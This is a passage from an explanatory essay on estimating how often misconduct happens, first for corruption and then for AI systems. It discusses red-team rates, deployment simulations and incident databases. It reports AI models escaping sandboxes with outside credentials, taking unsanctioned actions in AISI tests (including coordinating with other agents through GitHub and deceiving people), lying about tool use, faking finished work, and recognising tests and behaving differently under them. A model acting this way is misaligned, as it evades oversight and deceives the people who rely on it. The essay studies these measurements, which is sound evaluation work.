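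A regulator could copy the arrangement in Gujarat. It would sample sessions itself from all of a company's traffic, assign reviewers at random and pay them from a common fund. A second team would reread some of the sessions without seeing the first team's labels. The reviewers would need strict privacy rules. Customers with confidential data might still refuse to take part, but the regulator could at least publish the share of traffic those customers withheld.

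## Staged tests of officials and of AI models

A random sample of sessions may not contain the misconduct a reviewer is looking for. Staged tests avoid this problem because researchers create the occasion for misconduct themselves. They can also repeat the test while changing one detail at a time.

### Traffic violations and shell companies

*Corruption and Inequality at the Crossroad* (Fried, Lagunes and Venkataramani, 2010) describes an experiment in which four drivers committed identical traffic violations at a randomised series of junctions in Mexico City. Police officers were more likely to target drivers who looked lower class, and more likely to let affluent-looking drivers off with a warning. In interviews, officers associated wealth with the power to retaliate, which would make it riskier to ask a rich driver for a bribe.

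A survey could hardly have established this, because poorer drivers who report more bribes may simply commit more violations, drive in different districts or be more willing to admit paying. In the experiment, every driver committed the same violations. But with only four drivers, the effect of class is hard to separate from other differences, such as how each driver spoke to the police.

The experiment doesn't give a bribery rate for Mexico, or even for traffic police in the capital, because the researchers decided how many violations would take place. To estimate a rate, they would also need to know how many violations real drivers commit, where, and how often an officer sees them.

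Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2012) ran a much larger test for *Global Shell Games*. A shell company has no real business, and an official can use one to hide bribes if nobody can trace its owner. International standards therefore require the firms that set up companies to check who their customers are. The researchers posed as customers and sent more than 7,400 emails to more than 3,700 of these firms in 182 countries. In 48 per cent of the replies, the firm did not ask for proper identification, and in 22 per cent it did not ask for any identity documents.

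Firms in tax havens followed the rules more often than firms in the United States and Britain, contrary to both groups' reputations. The researchers also randomly varied the emails. Firms were much less likely to ask for certified documents when the customer offered extra money to avoid the rules, and reminding firms of the rules did not make them more likely to comply.

The 48 per cent is not the share of the world's shell companies with untraceable owners. It excludes firms that ignored the email, perhaps because it looked suspicious, and it counts a firm that sets up ten companies a year the same as one that sets up ten thousand. Some firms might also have asked for documents later, before registering anything. Because the firms are private, the test measures how well an anti-corruption rule works rather than how often officials take bribes.

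### Why a red-team rate is not a deployment rate

A red-team rate is the share of deliberately difficult or adversarial test runs in which a model misbehaves. Like the share of emails that got a compliant reply, it describes situations that testers chose. The rate in deployment depends on every situation that arises:

**deployed rate = sum over all situations of (how often the situation arises × how often the model misbehaves in it)**

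A red-team test measures how often a model misbehaves in the situations that the testers staged. It doesn't show how often those situations arise, or how the model behaves in situations that nobody thought to stage.

In this invented example, each session belongs to one of three situations.

| Situation (invented figures) | Share of sessions | Misbehaviour in that situation | Acts per million sessions |
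|---|---|---|---|
| Routine request | 98.99% | 1 in 100,000 | 10 |
| Task the agent cannot complete honestly | 1% | 2% | 200 |
| Task blocked by a security barrier | 0.01% | 30% | 30 |
| **Total** | **100%** | | **240** |

A red team that staged only the security barrier would report a misbehaviour rate of 30 per cent, more than a thousand times the deployed rate of 0.024 per cent. Most misbehaviour in deployment would come from impossible tasks, because they arise a hundred times as often as the security barrier, even though the agent behaves much better on them. A developer who wanted to reduce the number of acts of misbehaviour would do well to start with impossible tasks, although acts at the security barrier might be more serious.

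### Sandbox escapes by Claude models

A sandbox is a closed environment meant to keep an agent away from other systems. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, and Kovacs's *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (2026) reports that the new model was less inclined to escape from sandboxes in controlled tests. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), testers weakened a sandbox and recorded how often each model used credentials or files from outside it. Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1 per cent of scenarios, Claude Opus 5.5 in 3.3 per cent and the older Mythos 5 in 39 per cent.

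The large difference between Mythos 5 and the two newer models is informative because all three faced the same kind of scenario. The gap between 3.1 and 3.3 per cent is too small to matter. The three percentages do not measure the share of customers' sessions in which Claude leaves its sandbox, because few customers weaken a sandbox on purpose.

Even a large improvement in a test might not reduce misbehaviour in use. If an opening like this arose in 1 in 100,000 sessions with Mythos 5, the model would use outside credentials or files about 3.9 times per million sessions. If companies trusted Mythos 5.2 with riskier work, so that such openings arose in 1 in 10,000 sessions, the rate would still be 3.1 per million.

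The escape rate of 1.5 per cent that Mills reported is also for Opus 5.5. It is less than half of the model's other rate, 3.3 per cent, because the two tests used different situations and counted different acts. Neither figure is the model's overall escape rate. If a journalist compared one company's 1.5 per cent with another company's 3 per cent, the difference would probably reflect the tests more than the models.

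### The UK institute's 122 runs

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, a total that combines seven models tested different numbers of times. AISI gives the number of runs for the two models that took such actions, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that Mythos 5 did so in nine of its runs.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
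|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |
| **All seven** | **122** | **10** | **8%** |

The overall rate of 8 per cent depends on how many runs AISI gave each model. If every model had been run equally often and had behaved as it did here, the overall rate would have been about 3 per cent. If AISI had run only Mythos 5, it would have been 21 per cent.

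The rates for single models are also imprecise. Misbehaviour in nine of 43 runs is consistent with a true rate from about 11 to 35 per cent. The other five models averaged about nine runs each, and a model that misbehaved in 28 per cent of runs would have a 1 in 20 chance of completing nine runs without misbehaving.

These calculations treat the runs as independent, but the runs were not. One agent left public messages on the software platform GitHub, offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing accounts it had created. Later agents found and used them. Some of the ten runs may have gone wrong because an earlier one did, so the interval understates the true uncertainty.

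The agents had open internet access, no filters against hacking and no instruction not to deceive people. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to treat the task as unsolvable within its intended scope. The faulty prompt doesn't fully explain the behaviour, because AISI found similar actions in runs where the agent had the instructions it needed. AISI says that it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere, and that there is no clear indication of similar activity outside testing.

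Applying the rate to deployment requires knowing how often customers' agents get a very hard task, open internet access and no filters at the same time. This should almost never happen for customers of the public versions, which have the filters, but it could happen fairly often for security researchers with special access.

Blocked tasks may be the most important of these conditions. Lemieux and Abouzeid argue that in each of the three groups of incidents they examined, an agent had a goal, found the approved route blocked and used one of its own. AISI describes another case, in which a faulty setup made a security test impossible to solve. The model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own testing systems, and the attempt set off an alarm. Ordinary work also includes impossible tasks, such as a request for figures from a page that no longer exists. An agent can usually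 do less harm there, but it can still invent the figures.

AISI treats its rates of cheating in tests as minimums because the automated monitor can miss cases. Grader error affects red-team rates as it does audits, but the effect is smaller when misbehaviour is common. A grader that wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 clean runs hardly changes a rate of 21 per cent.

### When a model suspects a test

A firm might have asked for documents it wouldn't have wanted from a real customer if it suspected that the email about a shell company came from an undercover journalist. AI models can also recognise tests. In *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) examined the internal activity of Meta's Llama 3.3 while it read prompts from tests and from real use. A simple classifier could be used to distinguish the two kinds of prompt from this activity, which suggests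 that the model represents the difference internally but doesn't prove that the difference affects its behaviour.

Later models often recognise tests but seldom say so. *Evaluation Awareness*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, reports that when AISI tested Claude Opus 4.6, the model correctly identified tests 80 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for its predecessor. But it mentioned that it thought it was being tested in only 2.3 per cent of interactions, down from 11 per cent. A reviewer who searched the transcripts for such remarks would therefore have concluded that the model recognised tests less often than its predecessor.

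Anthropic now also examines models' internal activity for signs that they recognise a test. It says that Mythos 5 has significant rates of evaluation awareness and does not always put that awareness into words. For Mythos 5.2, an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity examined each transcript from an automated behavioural audit, and a judge then scored the evidence from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model internally treated the situation as a test and this shaped a real choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43 per cent of transcripts, against 36 per cent for Opus 5.5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 per cent for Opus 5.

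AISI used a looser criterion in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), which reports that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment test in 96 per cent of cases. The 43 per cent figure is more relevant to whether test results are valid, because a model can consider that possibility and still behave exactly as it would have otherwise.

Neither figure shows whether Mythos 5.2 behaves better or worse when it suspects a test. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic reports how common the awareness is, but gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of its effect. The objection is a strong one, because the direction determines whether a test rate is too low or too high:

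**measured rate = a × rate when the model suspects a test + (1 − a) × rate when it does not**

*a* is the share of runs in which the model suspects a test. Suppose the model suspects a test in 80 per cent of test runs but only 5 per cent of real sessions. If it misbehaves 1 per cent of the time when suspicious and 5 per cent otherwise, its misbehaviour rate will be 1.8 per cent in tests and 4.8 per cent in the same situations in real use. If it instead misbehaves 5 per cent of the time when suspicious and 1 per cent otherwise, the rates will be 4.2 per cent in tests and 1.2 per cent in real use.

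People usually worry about the first case, in which the model behaves better than usual during a test. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, an essay in Issues in Science and Technology, compares this to the software Volkswagen engineers wrote to detect emissions tests and change how the car ran during them. The essay adds that a model could learn to do the same without anyone intending it, because developers use test results to improve their models.

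In the second case, which also happens, a model does something drastic because it believes nobody real will suffer. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) studied this for AISI by rebuilding the July security exercise as a simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was targeting were part of the exercise, and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers showed similar results.

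Järviniemi and colleagues recommend counting bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model says it thinks its surroundings are simulated. This seems right, because Mythos 5 concluded in July that a real maintainer was simulated. A model that too readily decides it is in a simulation will sometimes make that mistake in deployment.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) asked the company's model GPT-5.2 to judge whether transcripts came from tests or from real users. It labelled as tests at least 98.9 per cent of the transcripts from each kind of conventional test they tried, but only 5.4 per cent of real conversations. The clues were often obvious, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file named as a solution. Some of the real conversations it misclassified came from users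 who were informally testing the model or wanted help with schoolwork.

They also found that GPT-5.2 reasoned about how it was being overseen or graded in 62 to 76 per cent of runs in two groups of alignment tests, compared with 0.12 per cent of real conversations.

### How OpenAI simulates a deployment

Williams and colleagues tried to avoid both problems, unrepresentative situations and suspicious models, by testing new models on real conversations. Their method has five steps:

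1. Draw a random sample of messages that users recently sent to the current model, with the conversation up to that point. Discard everything that came afterwards and remove details that identify the user.
2. Let the unreleased model write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.
4. Fix the instructions for the graders, then count how often each kind of misbehaviour occurs. The result is the forecast.
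5. After release, apply the same graders to the new model's real conversations and compare.

The sample contains each situation about as often as it arises, so testers don't have to imagine the situations or estimate their frequencies for the formula. Because the conversations are real, they also give the model fewer signs that it is being tested. On all three of the study's measures of evaluation awareness, the simulated conversations came within a factor of 2.6 of real ones.

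The study used about 1.3 million conversations with four OpenAI models, from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-5.4 in March 2026. It tracked 20 categories, 11 of which concern content that OpenAI doesn't allow, such as harassment or help with violent crime. Users often ask for that content, so many of these cases are closer to misuse than to AI misbehaviour. Eight of the other nine categories, such as lying about tool use, mostly fit the definition of AI misbehaviour, and the ninth is evaluation awareness.

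OpenAI's existing tests, called Challenging Prompts, use real prompts on which earlier models misbehaved. Williams and colleagues tested how well each method predicted whether a category of misbehaviour would become more or less common with the next model. Among categories whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 92 per cent of comparable cases and Challenging Prompts did so in 54 per cent.

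These percentages come from only 13 cases, of which the simulation got 12 right and Challenging Prompts 7. The simulation was right in all five cases where the two methods disagreed. If each method had been equally likely to be right in those cases, this would have happened about 1 time in 32, so the result is encouraging but not conclusive. In three of the five, Challenging Prompts had elicited no extremist content from any model, so it could not have detected a change. All 13 cases concern disallowed content, because Challenging Prompts doesn't cover deception. Across all 20 categories, again counting only changes of at least 1.5-fold, the simulation was right 84 per cent of the time.

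### Where the forecasts failed

The simulation looks less impressive when compared with the simpler forecast that each kind of misbehaviour will stay as common as it was with the previous model. The table shows five of the categories for GPT-5.4, as rates per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools or their results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
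| Claiming to have finished work that it had not | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Stating as true what its reasoning said was not | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Using a browser as a calculator while pretending to search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation accurately predicted a threefold rise in lying about tools. It also predicted that fabricated facts would fall by half, but they became more common. Its worst error was for the behaviour in the last row, which OpenAI calls calculator hacking. The simulation predicted a large fall, but the actual rate tripled, to 21 times the forecast.

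To compare the forecasts formally, Williams and colleagues scored each one by how surprising it made the result. If a method forecasts a rate p, and graders then find K cases in N replies, the score is:

**score = −[K × ln(p) + (N − K) × ln(1 − p)] ÷ N**

The simulation scored better in 11 of 20 categories than assuming that rates would not change. But its average score was no better, because its errors in predicting fabricated facts and calculator hacking outweighed its success in predicting lying about tools.

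Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation gave the better forecast in 8 of the 11 categories that changed at least 1.5-fold. That shows where the method adds information, but a company can't know before release which categories will change. If it used the simulation for every category, it would also get worse forecasts for most of those that stayed much the same, since the simulation did better in only 3 of those 9.

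The study also reports a correlation of 0.91 between the logarithms of forecast and real rates across three releases. The correlation is high mostly because some kinds of misbehaviour are about a hundred times as common as others. For GPT-5.4, the correlation calculated from the published rates is about 0.88 for the simulation's forecasts and about 0.87 for the previous model's rates.

The main cause of the largest errors seems fixable. When the researchers gave GPT-5.4 the openings of its own real conversations, the simulated rates still differed from the real ones. The changed mix of conversations could not explain this, so the simulated environment must have differed from the real one, for example in how its tools worked. The researchers estimate that the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold with a perfect environment. They think most of the mismatch came from software they have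 since corrected, but to prove this, a corrected forecast would have to succeed on a future model.

The forecasts for GPT-5.4 were also not made entirely in advance. Williams and colleagues registered their first set on 6 March 2026, before release, then improved the method and filed new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the results. After correcting two errors that had both favoured the simulation, they no longer treat its advantage over Challenging Prompts in predicting GPT-5.4's rates as a confirmed result. They disclosed all of this, which makes the study easier to trust than most company evaluations. But OpenAI employees tested their company's own models on its own data, with another of its models as grader, and outsiders can't repeat the main analysis.

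### The traffic that OpenAI left out

The forecasts cover only part of what people do with OpenAI's models. The main study left out business customers on ChatGPT Enterprise, companies that build the models into their own products, users of the coding agent Codex, OpenAI's own staff, temporary chats and conversations with attached files. It also excluded anyone who had not allowed OpenAI to use their conversations to improve its models. The study therefore includes little agent use, although most of the severe incidents on record involve agents.

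Agents are harder to simulate because their next step depends on files and websites that may have changed since the original session. Letting an unreleased model act on the real ones could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. In a separate experiment with about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees, another model simulated plausible responses to the agent's commands. This simulator could consult the original session, a copy of the code from that time and a collection of past responses. When it had these aids, a model judging which session was real chose the simulated one 49.5 per cent of the time, about as often as by guessing. Without them, the rate was 11.6 per cent.

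That experiment shows that a simulation can look realistic to a model. The researchers also found that when GPT-5.4 replayed its own sessions, it misbehaved about as often as it had in the real ones. They have not yet reported whether the method predicts how a new agent will behave after release.

Outsiders can use a weaker version of the method with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users agreed to publication in return for free access to ChatGPT. Williams and colleagues had three newer models each answer 100,000 of these conversations. Forecasts based on the answers were wrong by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private data. The WildChat forecasts correctly identified which of two models would misbehave more in 64 per cent of comparisons, against 50 per cent for guessing.

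Without access to a model's private reasoning, the average error for deception and similar categories rose only from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold, a difference that could be due to chance. University researchers could therefore roughly compare companies for ordinary chat. It is unclear whether WildChat would work as well for other companies' models, since all its conversations took place on ChatGPT.

### What only adversarial tests can reach

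Simulations, like audits of random samples, seldom include rare disasters. Suppose that a situation arises once in ten million conversations, and that a model does something catastrophic in half of these cases. A simulation of one million conversations has about a 10 per cent chance of including the situation. A red team that stages it 100 times would expect to see the catastrophe about 50 times, and could then change the model and test again.

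This is the best argument for adversarial tests, and Williams and colleagues accept it. They suggest that future simulations could oversample risky conversations and then correct for this, as auditors can with long agent sessions. But the correction works only for situations that occur in the old conversations. If a new model can control a laboratory or place orders with suppliers, no conversation with its predecessor will show what it does with those abilities, so someone has to stage the situation.

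Knowing that a model can do something is also useful when nobody knows how often it will. A company can decide to prevent an act without knowing its frequency. Before July 2026, AISI had never seen an agent try to manipulate real people through invented identities. One such run was enough to justify live monitoring and tighter control of internet access.

A low rate of misbehaviour in red-team tests is harder to interpret than a high one, which at least proves that the problem exists. A low rate could mean that the model is safe in that situation, that it recognised the test, or that the testers didn't push hard enough.

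### Harm that model tests may not cover

Red teams and simulations test what a model does, but the harm may depend on who uses it and where. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) used the OECD monitor, AIAAIC and the AI Incident Database to collect 1,331 publicly reported incidents involving children. They classified each incident by the failure that contributed to it most directly.

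| Main failure | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| How people deployed, governed or supervised the system | 779 | 59% |
| Misuse | 297 | 22% |
| The model's own behaviour or reliability | 196 | 15% |
| Handling of private data | 59 | 4% |

Jiao and colleagues conclude that benchmarks and red-team tests of models can't by themselves anticipate the harms to children that news reports most often document. For example, pupils at a school in Spain used an app to make fake nude images of their classmates. The app did what its users wanted, so a test of whether it follows instructions would have found nothing wrong. At an American school, an AI system mistook a pupil's bag of crisps for a gun, and armed police handcuffed the pupil. The researchers classify this as a model failure, but it became serious because nobody checked the alarm before the police responded.

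The study doesn't measure how much benchmarks would miss, because Jiao and colleagues did not run any against the incidents. The shares also depend on difficult judgements. When two people classified the type of failure in a sample of 150 incidents, their agreement was only 0.67 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and the researchers call these findings provisional. The incidents come mostly from news reports, so the 15 per cent is not the share of all harm to children that models cause.

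A staged test can also cover how a model is deployed. A Washington Post journalist who tested Snapchat's chatbot found that it discussed unsuitable topics with accounts registered to 13-year-olds. Jiao and colleagues list this as a failure of deployment. The developer could have run the same test before release by including the user's age in the test situation.

Harms that develop slowly are harder to stage. Jiao and colleagues describe a 14-year-old who killed himself after months of conversation with a companion chatbot, and note that such a conversation can end in harm without any single reply crossing a safety threshold. OpenAI's simulation would probably miss such cases too, because it generates and grades only one reply at a time. To catch them, testers would have to simulate weeks of conversation with a vulnerable user or follow real users over a similar period.

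## Combining sources into one estimate

Surveys, case counts, audits and staged tests each miss different things, so it makes sense to combine them. The World Bank has combined sources on corruption since the 1990s. Its Control of Corruption indicator is one of six governance indicators, which together draw on 35 sources and cover more than 200 economies. The Corruption Perceptions Index takes a simple average of its sources, but the World Bank gives more weight to sources it considers more precise.

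### How the World Bank weights its sources

Jiang, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *The Worldwide Governance Indicators*, describe the current method. They treat each source's score for a country as an imperfect signal of something nobody can observe directly:

**score = a + b × (g + error)**

Here g is how well the country controls corruption, on a scale where the long-run global average is 0 and most countries fall between −2.5 and 2.5. The numbers a and b convert g to the source's scale. The error includes mistaken perceptions and the gap between what the source covers and corruption as a whole. For example, a source that covers only elected officials misses bribery by civil servants.

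Subtracting a from a score and dividing by b puts all the sources on the same scale. The World Bank then calculates a weighted sum of these rescaled scores. Each source's weight depends on its precision, which is 1 divided by the variance of its error:

**weight = source's precision ÷ (1 + total precision of all sources)**

**90% margin of error = 1.64 ÷ √(1 + total precision of all sources)**

The extra 1 pulls every estimate towards the global average, most strongly for countries with few or imprecise sources. This invented example has three sources, in a year when the global average is 0.

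| Source (invented figures) | Rescaled score | Standard deviation of error | Precision | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert rating A | −1.0 | 0.5 | 4 | 0.4 |
| Expert rating B | −0.8 | 0.5 | 4 | 0.4 |
| Household survey | +0.5 | 1.0 | 1 | 0.1 |

The estimate is 0.4 × (−1.0) + 0.4 × (−0.8) + 0.1 × 0.5 = −0.67. The total precision is 10, so the margin is 1.64 ÷ √10, or 0.52. The country's score is therefore probably between −1.19 and −0.15, which is worse than average. The household survey hardly affects the result.

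The World Bank can't observe each source's error, so it infers the size of the error from how closely the sources agree across countries. If two global sources score countries similarly, it treats both as precise. It compares scores from sources that cover only one region with an estimate based on the global sources. A regional household survey that disagrees with global experts will therefore look imprecise, even if the households are right.

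The World Bank revised the method in December 2025. It used to set the global average to zero every year, so the indicator could show a country changing relative to others but not a change in the global average. The average can now change from year to year, while a, b and the size of each source's error stay fixed. The bank also added three household survey programmes and a scale from 0 to 100, and recalculated every score back to 1996. Jiang and colleagues found no clear global trend in control of corruption from 1996 to 2024, which gives little support to Transparency International's statement that corruption is worsening globally.

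Changes within a country are also hard to detect. Using the older method, *The Worldwide Governance Indicators* (Kaufmann and Kraay, 2024) found that only 0.2 per cent of one-year changes across the six indicators were large enough that the two years' margins of error did not overlap. For changes over 27 years, the share was 13 per cent.

### When agreement comes from shared errors

The formulas assume that errors in one source are unrelated to errors in the others. Razafindrakoto and Roubaud argue that this is probably false because experts influence one another. They report, for example, that the Economist Intelligence Unit's analysts adjusted their judgements in light of the Corruption Perceptions Index, which used many of the same sources as the World Bank. Experts may also all give better scores to countries whose economies are growing.

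Shared errors make the margin too small because they don't cancel out. If the errors of the two expert ratings in the example have a correlation of 0.75, the correct margin for the estimate of −0.67 is 0.66 instead of 0.52. In the extreme case that Kaufmann and Kraay describe, one source copies the other, and the two provide no more information than one.

The weights can also be wrong, because the model estimates a source's precision from its agreement with the other sources. Suppose that across many countries the two expert ratings correlate at 0.80 with each other and at 0.63 with the household survey. Two different explanations fit these figures equally well.

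| | Experts precise, errors independent | Experts imprecise, errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of each expert's error | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Correlation between the experts' errors | 0 | 0.6 |
| Standard deviation of the survey's error | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Best estimate for the country | −0.67 | 0.03 |
| Margin for that estimate | ±0.52 | ±0.66 |

If the second explanation is true, the country is about average and the survey is the best source. The model would still give −0.67 with a margin of 0.52, but estimates made this way would need a margin of about 1.0. Further analysis of the three sets of scores could not show which explanation is right.

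This matters because the indicator has relied heavily on experts. According to Razafindrakoto and Roubaud, household surveys had an average weight of only about 8 per cent in 2002. Of the eight African countries they studied, only Mali had any household survey among its sources that year.

In *The Worldwide Governance Indicators Project: Answering the Critics* (2007), the indicator's creators, Kaufmann, Kraay and Mastruzzi, reject 11 criticisms from four papers. On shared errors, they argue that sources are unlikely to make exactly the same mistakes, and that sources may agree because they are accurate. Both points are fair, but shared errors don't have to be identical to make the margin of error too small.

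Kaufmann and Kraay later offered some evidence, which they call "suggestive, not conclusive". They reasoned that commercial risk analysts might copy one another, but were less likely to share errors with the executives who answer business surveys. If copying was common, the analysts' ratings should agree with one another more than with the surveys. This was not the case for five of the six indicators, and agreement among the analysts did not increase over time.

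Household reports of bribes would be a better comparison than business surveys, because executives and risk analysts may read the same news and be equally impressed by economic growth. In Razafindrakoto and Roubaud's study, the experts' views did not match the household reports.

The World Bank also tests whether its choice of sources and weights affects the results. Scores calculated with equal weights have a correlation of at least 0.97 with the published ones, and scores calculated without any one source have a correlation of at least 0.96. No single source or weight therefore determines the results. The tests can't detect an error that most sources share, because it remains in the average whichever source is left out.

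### Which AI sources share errors

The AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor both depend on news reports, so a rise in both is weaker evidence of a real increase than it seems. Mengesha and colleagues note that such databases tend to favour dramatic events reported in English. Other AI sources are connected in similar ways.

| Sources | What they share | Error they could both make |
|---|---|---|
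| AI Incident Database and OECD monitor | News reports | Missing failures that journalists find dull |
| Incident databases and expert grades of companies | News reports | Overreacting to a scandal |
| METR's catalogue and other lists of agent incidents | Companies' own disclosures | Making candid companies look worse |
| Two automated reviews of transcripts | The same grader, or one trained in a similar way | Missing the same kinds of lie |

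A shared grader is easy to overlook. Claude models scored the complaints on X for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and also reviewed Anthropic's transcripts. The complaints and the transcripts are separate evidence, but if Claude models tend to rate misbehaviour as acceptable when a certain excuse is given, both reviews could miss it. Adding a grader from another company would help, though models trained on similar text may still make some of the same errors.

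Sources are more useful together when their errors have different causes. A user survey can fail because people forget misbehaviour or don't notice it, whereas a log review can fail because the grader misreads a transcript or the log is incomplete. Records from outside websites don't depend on users' memories or on the logs. If all three sources showed a rise, a shared error would be less likely to explain it.

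### Estimating what two lists missed

Two incomplete lists can sometimes show how many cases are missing from both. Biologists use this overlap method to count fish. They mark the fish in one catch, release them, and see what share of a second catch has marks. For incidents, suppose one list has n1 entries, another has n2, and m incidents appear in both. If the second list is equally likely to include any incident, whether or not the first one does, then it should include the same share of the first list's incidents as of all incidents. This gives:

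**total ≈ n1 × n2 ÷ m**

In an invented example, one list has 120 incidents, another has 80, and 24 appear in both, so the estimated total is 120 × 80 ÷ 24 = 400. The lists contain 176 different incidents, so about 224 would be missing from both. A 95 per cent interval that accounts only for chance would run from roughly 280 to 520.

The assumption fails when both lists rely on the news, because widely reported incidents are likely to appear in both and obscure ones in neither. The next table shows a scenario that would produce the same lists.

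| Incidents (invented figures) | True number | First list | Second list | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Widely reported | 250 | 100 | 60 | 24 |
| Barely reported | 1,750 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Noticed by nobody | 10,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **12,000** | **120** | **80** | **24** |

For the widely reported incidents alone, the formula correctly gives 100 × 60 ÷ 24 = 250. For both reported groups together, it gives 400 when the true number is 2,000. The shared news sources make the overlap, m, too large, and since m is the denominator, the estimate is too small.

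The 10,000 unnoticed incidents don't affect the calculation, because the lists would be the same if there were none or a million. The overlap method can only estimate the number of incidents that had some chance of appearing in each list, so it misses lies that no user discovers and failures that companies keep secret. It also misses any event that fails one of Mengesha and colleagues' six filters in both databases.

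Direct copying also makes the estimate too small. The AI Incident Database and AIAAIC are a poor pair because AIAAIC was one of the database's main contributors. Failing to recognise the same incident in both lists makes the estimate too large. If a researcher matched only 12 of the 24 shared incidents, the estimate would double to 800. A plausible total could therefore result from two errors that cancel out.

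The method works much better if one of the lists is a random sample, because a session's inclusion then can't depend on whether its user complained or a journalist wrote about it. An AI company could draw such a sample from its own logs and check how many of the cases of misbehaviour in it had been reported.

### Calibrating user reports with an audit

Calibration means using an audit to estimate what share of misbehaviour users report, and then using that share to interpret later reports. An AI company could do this in four steps:

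1. Draw a random sample of sessions, find those with misbehaviour, and correct for grader errors.
2. Ask the users of those sessions what they noticed and whether they reported it, before telling them what the reviewers found.
3. Check their answers against the company's record of complaints.
4. Divide later counts of genuine reports by the share of cases that users reported.

The company should also question some users whose sessions had no misbehaviour, to see how often people report problems that did not occur.

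All the figures in this example are invented. A company handles 50 million sessions in a month and audits 2 million of them. Reviewers confirm misbehaviour in 4,000, or 0.2 per cent. Of these 4,000 sessions, users noticed the misbehaviour in 600 (15 per cent) and reported it in 120 (3 per cent).

Across all 50 million sessions, the audit implies 100,000 cases, and the company should have received about 3,000 genuine reports. So far the reports add nothing to the audit. They become useful later, because reports keep arriving while audits are expensive. If the company receives 6,000 genuine reports in a month six months later, the corrected count is:

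**6,000 ÷ 0.03 = 200,000 cases**

The audit found only 120 reported cases, so chance alone gives an interval of about 170,000 to 240,000. The company would conclude that misbehaviour had roughly doubled.

That conclusion depends on users still reporting 3 per cent of cases. Suppose the company has since launched a coding agent for professional programmers, who check its work closely and can report a problem with one click.

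| Product (invented figures) | True cases | Share reported | Reports | Corrected count at 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original assistant | 100,000 | 3% | 3,000 | 100,000 |
| New coding agent | 20,000 | 15% | 3,000 | 100,000 |
| **Total** | **120,000** | | **6,000** | **200,000** |

Cases have risen by 20 per cent, but the corrected count has doubled. Readers couldn't detect the mistake from the total number of reports, and the interval doesn't include the true figure. If the new product were instead a companion chatbot whose users rarely complained, the corrected count would be too low.

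A company can solve this by auditing each new product and calculating that product's own reporting share. It should also recalibrate after major news stories, changes to the complaint form and new model versions, since any of these could change what people notice or report. Even then, the estimate will omit misbehaviour that both reviewers and users miss.

### An index of AI incidents and use

Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) tried to find out from public data whether AI was going wrong less often per unit of use, much as road deaths are measured per vehicle mile. They did not claim to estimate an absolute rate. Their report, *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, is about insuring AI agents, and Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company.

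They built one index of incidents and another of use, setting each data series to 1 in 2023 where possible and then averaging.

| Incident index | Usage index |
|---|---|
| Incidents involving generative AI in the AI Incident Database | Monthly users of Google's Gemini |
| OpenAI's content moderation, legal notices from the EU and reports of child abuse material | Weekly users of ChatGPT |
| Anthropic's account bans and reports of child abuse material | Daily messages to ChatGPT |
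| Lawsuits involving generative AI | Units of text (tokens) that models processed |
| | Business spending on access to models, counted twice |

By 2025 the incident index had risen to 3.8 times its 2023 level and the usage index to 19.3 times, so incidents per unit of use appeared to have fallen by about 80 per cent. Trout and colleagues repeated the calculation, leaving out one or two of the series each time. The ratio fell in 44 of the 45 versions, and they concluded that use was growing substantially faster than incidents.

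The exception was the version that left out both the AI Incident Database and the lawsuits, in which the ratio rose sharply. Its incident index contained only the companies' disclosures, which had little data for 2023, so Trout and colleagues are right to distrust it. But the exception also means that the estimated fall relies on counts of news stories and lawsuits.

Trout and colleagues are frank about the weaknesses of their incident index, and say that it may not measure what they want it to. They list these biases, among others:

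- More public attention to AI produces more reports, but journalists may lose interest as failures become routine.
- A company that invests more in detection finds more violations, and its figures include harm that it prevented.
- Lawsuits depend on lawyers and legal theories as well as on harm.
- Businesses have reasons to hide their failures.
- Models that reason at length process far more text for the same task, and Google runs AI on every search, so the usage index is inflated.

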